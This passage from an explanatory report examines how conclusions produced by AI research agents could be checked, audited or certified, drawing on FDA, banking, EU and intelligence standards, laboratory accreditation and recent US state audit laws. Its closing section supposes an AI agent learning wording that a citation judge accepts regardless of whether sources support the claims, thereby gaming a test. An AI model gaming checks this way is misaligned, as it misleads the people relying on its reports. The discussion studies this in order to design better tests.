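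The framework doesn't cover AI that companies use to discover drugs or reduce office work. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, doesn't bind companies, but a company that ignores it risks having reviewers reject its evidence.

### Banking

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money the bank could lose. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing the risk that such models are wrong. Its central idea is effective challenge, in which competent people who did not build the model look for its flaws and have enough influence to get them fixed.

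Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts. Reviewers check whether the model's theory, data and assumptions are sound. They monitor whether the model still works as conditions change. They also compare its predictions with outcomes, for example by checking whether 3% of borrowers defaulted when the model predicted 3%. The documentation must let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works and what its limitations and key assumptions are.

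In April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The new version keeps the main ideas about validation and independent challenge but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank could still apply the same principles to a research agent, although the guidance does not cover such agents.

The methods would also need some adaptation. A lending model makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times, so a bank soon has many outcomes to compare with the predictions. A research agent may answer a different question each time, and for a question such as whether a programme caused a fall in readmissions, no later event will show whether the answer was right.

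### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets record-keeping and transparency requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. The provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that state its accuracy and known limitations.

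Under Article 86, if a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, unlike the duty to mark synthetic content. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

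The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people in the EU a related right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result.

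The court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company could instead tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with an income €300 higher, which would show that the result depended on her income. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

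The ruling applies to automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't require anyone to show that the assessment was accurate, although a customer who knows which data mattered can more easily find a mistake.

### Intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies have the most complete requirements for a written conclusion. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 contains nine standards for their analytic reports, three of which correspond closely to the managers' questions. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements.

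An analyst should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Another standard requires analysts to consider alternative explanations. The directive provides a fixed vocabulary for likelihoods, in which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence in a judgement is separate from likelihood, and an analyst may not put both in the same sentence.

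Under these standards, the hospital's "90% confidence" would be unacceptable. A better version might read: "The programme likely lowered readmissions. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have no records from other hospitals and have assumed that the two groups of patients were comparable. If they were not, we could learn little about the programme from the data." The word "likely" is based on the managers' earlier estimate of about 80%, which is at the top of the range for that term.

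The agencies evaluate their own reports against the standards, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also reviews a selection. These reviewers can easily tell whether a report has a paragraph on assumptions, but not whether the paragraph is complete.

### What each demand covers

| Demand | Sources | Derivation | Assumptions | Uncertainty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
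| Rule 707 (draft) | Yes | Yes, normally through an expert | Not separately | Error rates may serve as proof | Judge and opposing party |
| FDA, advice to clinicians | Yes | General logic | Partly | Validation results and gaps in the data | Clinician |
| FDA, evidence on drugs (draft of 2025) | Yes | How the company built and tested the model | Partly | Yes | FDA reviewers |
| US bank guidance | Yes | Yes, for the model | Yes | Yes | Independent validators, then bank supervisors |
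| EU AI Act | Partly | Logs and interpretable output | Partly | Stated accuracy | Mostly the provider, then public authorities |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Personal data used | Yes, for the decision | No | No | Affected person, with a regulator or court |
| Directive 203 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agencies and the Director's office |

Only Directive 203 requires all four in the report the reader receives. It also assumes a human analyst whom a supervisor can question and hold responsible. The bank guidance is nearly as complete, but it covers a model a bank uses repeatedly, not a single conclusion.

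The people who check also have very different incentives. In a lawsuit, the opposing party has a strong incentive to look for an incomplete extract or a biased prompt, and can hire its own expert. A clinician with other patients waiting has a reason to check quickly. A provider that assesses its own system under the AI Act would prefer to find nothing wrong, although public authorities can investigate later.

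None of these demands applies to the hospital's report. It doesn't recommend treatment for an individual patient or support a drug application. It also makes no decision about a particular person, so the AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not cover it even after 2027. If the company sued for its bonus, a judge might examine the 0.88 closely, but by then the managers would already have decided whether to fund the programme for another year.

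## What certification needs and which parts are missing

Before the budget meeting, the hospital's managers could have the water on their wards tested by a laboratory whose competence an outside body has examined. No established scheme offers a comparable check of the 0.88.

### How laboratory testing works

Suppose the laboratory tests one bottle of water for lead. It measures an exact property, micrograms of lead per litre, and the World Health Organization's guideline value is 10. The method has a known error, so the laboratory might report 8.0 ± 1.2, a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The laboratory also checks its instruments by measuring reference samples, such as water that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sells with a certified lead content.

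An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent to do its work. The accreditation body comes back for further checks and can suspend a laboratory that fails them. Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many of them and scores each result:

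z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / allowed standard deviation

If the accepted value is 10 and the allowed standard deviation is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.6 scores 3.2. A score above 3 or below −3 normally counts as a failure.

To issue a certificate, an independent body compares the result with the published requirement, here the guideline value of 10. At 8.0 ± 1.2, the whole range is below 10, so the water passes. At 9.5 ± 1.2, the verdict depends on a rule for borderline results, which the laboratory and its customer should agree on beforehand.

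The result covers a single bottle, so certifying one item at a time is not odd in principle. It is practical for laboratories because they measure the same thing in every bottle.

### Which parts exist for AI conclusions

| Part | Water test | AI system's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Specified property | Micrograms of lead per litre | Exists for narrow matters, such as whether a script reproduces a number |
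| Test with known error | ± 1.2 micrograms | Small studies of citation judges and graders |
| Reference cases | Water with a certified lead content | Labelled citations, planted errors and solved problems |
| Accredited bodies | Laboratories that meet ISO/IEC 17025 | None for conclusions |
| Repeat checks | Proficiency tests | A few research experiments |
| Consequences | Loss of accreditation, lawsuits | General law on contracts and fraud |

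Some narrow properties are already precise enough to certify. An independent body could certify that the agent's script gives 0.88 on a particular extract, or that Lean accepts a proof of a particular theorem that uses only the standard axioms. To certify that the programme lowered readmissions, the body would need published requirements for how complete the extract must be, which analyses are defensible and how many of them must agree. Nobody has written requirements for this that statisticians generally accept.

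A certifying body would have to measure a citation judge's error separately for each field, because the error measured on web research may not hold for medical trials. Water tests don't have this problem when used on tap water, since the error measured on one bottle also applies to the next.

Reference cases are easier to make for auditors than for conclusions. A group of hospitals could plant 20 errors in real reports and send the reports to a would-be auditor. If the auditor found 18, its true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Such a test would still be a good start, because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the programme worked.

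The closest thing to a proficiency test so far is Gao and Xiao's experiment, in which a second model repeated their assessment of ten published papers and reached the same overall verdict on six. Few people would rely on certificates from laboratories that disagreed this often.

### Certificates for organisations and applications

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it manages its development or use of AI. The bodies that audit and certify these systems can also be accredited, and ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for them since July 2025.

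If the hospital's vendor had such a certificate, the managers would know that the vendor had procedures for finding and correcting mistakes, but not whether its agent had made one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, companies and auditors, warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. It recommends joint schemes that would cover both the management system and the product.

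*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, proposes a scheme from the University of Milan that gets closer to what an agent does. A certification authority would define a property and the evidence for it, and an accredited laboratory would collect the evidence. The evidence can cover the model's original training, its adaptation to a task, its responses to prompts and what it produces, such as code or decisions. Because a language model can behave acceptably in more than one way, the authority draws up a graph of acceptable behaviours. The application passes if the laboratory can verify at least one complete path through the graph.

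They tried this on an application that picks security checks for cloud systems. One property was resistance to order bias. The application chose m checks from a list, then chose again after the researchers had shuffled the list:

order bias = 1 − (number of checks chosen both times / m)

The hospital could run the same test on its agent's choice of papers. If the agent picked 14 papers from 50 search results, and only 7 of those after the results were shuffled, the bias would be 0.5. In the Milan tests, the average bias ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 across four open models, all now old, and was higher for longer lists. Unless random sampling was switched off, some of this measured bias would have appeared even without shuffling.

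Bena and colleagues leave the authority to set the highest bias it will tolerate. They don't recommend a value, and they allow it to set no limit at all. In their example certificate, the application had a bias of 0.64, which means that almost two thirds of its choices changed on average. A reader who saw only the words "resilience to order bias" would probably expect something better. If the developer keeps the original training secret, the scheme also lets a laboratory leave it out or rely on documents about it. The scheme certifies a property of an application, so even a strict certificate would not establish that the agent had chosen the right 14 papers on a given day.

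### Audits of developers

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year to report whether they have "substantially complied" with the section, which requires them, among other things, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model.

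A risk counts as catastrophic here if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model without human oversight, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A wrong risk ratio in a hospital report falls far outside this definition. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant even if its agents miscite half of their sources.

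Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Under California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks, which the law calls "independent verification organizations". The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any company to hire one. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, covered audits of the AI system or model itself, but neither version mentions individual outputs.

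A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case for enforcement. Auditors therefore face some of the consequences that a laboratory faces for issuing false results. However, the summary describes information that auditors must supply but no test of their competence, so registration is weaker than accreditation.

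The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also about developers. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Why nobody certifies conclusions

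In 2024, the Schwartz Reisman working group described AI certification as "almost ready but not running yet". It blamed unclear objectives and responsibilities, weak demand and unfinished standards. The group focused mainly on certifying organisations and systems, where much has since changed. ISO/IEC 42001, which the group discussed as a draft, is now in use, and an Illinois law has created demand that doesn't depend on customers. At least one developer, OpenAI, endorsed the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

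The most basic obstacle to certifying conclusions is still the lack of an agreed property to certify. The working group cited a count of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI and argued that governments, not standards committees, should decide what certification is for. Bena and colleagues find that even the familiar word "robustness" has several meanings when researchers apply it to language models. "Citation recall" also has several meanings, so a certificate for it would mean little until its issuer chose a definition.

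A related problem is finding reference cases with known answers. Someone can add a weighed amount of lead to a bottle of pure water and know the right answer, but nobody knows the true effect of the hospital's programme. Bena and colleagues point out that people must label reference answers by hand, which takes a long time, and that using a language model as the judge is circular because the judge must also be assessed. Planted errors avoid this circularity for some defects, but they can't supply the correct answer to an open question.

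Nobody routinely certifies that a script reproduces a number, even though that property is clear and the test is easy. Weak demand explains this better than either obstacle does. The managers can use the report without a certificate, and if they want a rerun, they can ask an analyst. *The Missing Layer*, fathomai's set of interviews with companies and evaluators, reports that demand for AI assurance comes in isolated requests, which are hard to build a business on. fathomai argues for more assurance and chose whom to interview, so the interviews are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

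Unclear liability reduces demand further. If the hospital funded a useless programme because of the 0.88, it might blame the vendor, which might blame the model's developer. A certifier would not know how much of the loss it might have to pay. fathomai reports that insurers can't price such risks without claims histories and independent evaluations, and that the organisation deploying an AI system usually bears the loss.

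A certificate would be worth more if it protected its holder in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version of the California bill would have let private bodies certify AI models. Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. The legislature dropped this provision. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case in a lawsuit over harm. Dropping the provision was probably wise while the tests are immature, but it also removed a strong reason to pay for certification.

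Cost is a convincing explanation for why routine reports aren't certified, but a poor one for important decisions. If certifying an infusion pump costs $200,000 and the manufacturer sells 50,000, the cost is $4 per pump. The cost of certifying a conclusion can't be spread this way because the certificate covers only one report, and auditing the report may take more work than producing it. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told fathomai that hiring external auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that for high-risk decisions it becomes "almost a standard". If the hospital's programme costs $2 million a year, two weeks of a statistician's time adds little to the total.

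An auditor would have less trouble getting access at the hospital than at a developer. The hospital owns the patient records and can keep the script, so an auditor could check the 0.88 without seeing the model's weights. But the auditor would need the vendor's help to find out whether the vendor had discarded other runs. Illinois gives its auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, although a developer may make them read the materials on its premises and restrict their notes. A hospital would have to require similar access in its contract with the vendor.

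Independence is harder to arrange, because someone has to pay the auditor. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, told fathomai that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible right now". Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but in Illinois the developer still picks the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

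An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. Checking an AI system's report is also less clear-cut than measuring smoke, so a lenient auditor probably has more room to overlook problems.

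Rapid change in AI is the weakest explanation for the lack of certified conclusions, although it is a serious problem for certified systems. The working group asked what a certificate means if the software has changed since the test. A certificate for the 0.88 would refer to a fixed report, script and extract, which a new model would not alter. Rapid change would affect this certificate only through the certifier's tools. If the certifier used a language model to judge citations, it would have to measure the error rate again whenever that model changed.

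### Certifying the system or naming a person

Certifying a research agent instead of each of its conclusions is reasonable when the agent is consistent, its error rate on similar questions is known and its mistakes do little harm. One certificate would cover thousands of reports, just as factories don't certify every light bulb. Most hospitals would accept a certified agent that was wrong in 2% of its summaries of ward meetings.

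It is less convincing for the 0.88, because one system can give different results on the same task, as the Moorfields agent did. Measuring an error rate also requires a set of similar questions with known answers, so the problem of reference cases applies here too. A system certificate could still help the managers decide how closely to check a report.

Others would rather make a named professional responsible. Engineers and accountants already sign their work, and Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature. The redraft of Rule 707 would normally require an expert to explain AI evidence. Dave Garland, an investor, told fathomai, "You can outsource a task to AI, but you cannot outsource the accountability." A statistician who signs the hospital's report can lose clients or face a lawsuit, and can also ask a nurse whether the follow-up calls took place.

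For a single important decision, having a named professional sign the report is probably the best arrangement available now. But a signature improves the report only if the signatory checks it, which takes the same logs, reruns and alternative analyses that a certifier would need. fathomai warns that human review is prone to failures such as automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Naming a professional settles who is liable, but the checks still have to be good enough to find the errors, and a statistician who has to sign 40 machine-written reports a day will have little time for such checks.

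### Unearned trust

A certificate could also do harm if readers trusted it too much. The confusion between certifying a management system and certifying a product is one sign of this risk. California's legislature evidently expected another misunderstanding, because SB 813 requires the agency to publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

Whether a certificate does more good than harm depends on how good the test is and on what readers stop doing once they have it. Suppose 20% of reports contain a serious error, and the managers would catch half of these by reading carefully. About 11% of the reports they accept would then be wrong (10 of every 90). Now suppose they rely on a certificate instead, from a test that passes 95% of sound reports:

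| Serious errors the test catches | Certified reports that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 70% | 6 of 82, or 7% |
| 30% | 14 of 90, or 16% |

If the managers stop reading carefully, the better test still makes them safer, but the worse one leaves them worse off than having no test. If they kept reading carefully and also used the better test, only about 4% of the accepted reports would be wrong, assuming their reading and the test missed errors independently.

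These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much less carefully people read a report that carries a certificate. They are still a good argument for printing the detection rate on the certificate and listing what the test did not cover. A statement such as "The script reproduces 0.88 on this extract; nobody checked whether the extract is complete" is much harder to misread than "certified".

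### Producers who learn to pass the test

Producers will also adapt to any test that affects their income. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. An AI vendor could game a test without intending to. If it trained its agent to satisfy a citation judge, the agent might learn wording that the judge tends to accept, whether or not the sources supported the claims.

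Some checks are harder to cheat than others. Once independent experts have fixed a theorem's formal statement, practically the only way to get it past Lean is to prove it. Rerunning a script is almost as reliable for confirming that it gives 0.88, but a vendor could try many scripts and submit the one with the best number. Citation judges and checks for required paragraphs are the easiest to cheat, because the vendor can reword a report until it passes.

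Laboratories face a similar temptation to take extra care with proficiency samples, which is why some organisers disguise them as ordinary ones. A certifier of conclusions could likewise keep part of its test secret and recheck a random sample of certified reports by a more expensive method. Rechecks deter a vendor that cares only about money if

chance of a recheck × chance of detection × penalty > saving from cheating

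If a vendor saves $500 per report by skipping the required checks, and the certifier rechecks 2% of reports and detects 80% of the cheating in them, the penalty has to exceed $31,250 per detected case (500 / 0.016) to make skipping them unprofitable. The penalty would not stop an agent from exploiting a weakness in the test that the agent's developers hadn't noticed, because they would not know there was anything to prevent. To stop that, the certifier would have to compare certified conclusions with later evidence, such as the readmission records of neighbouring hospitals, and change the test when they didn't match.
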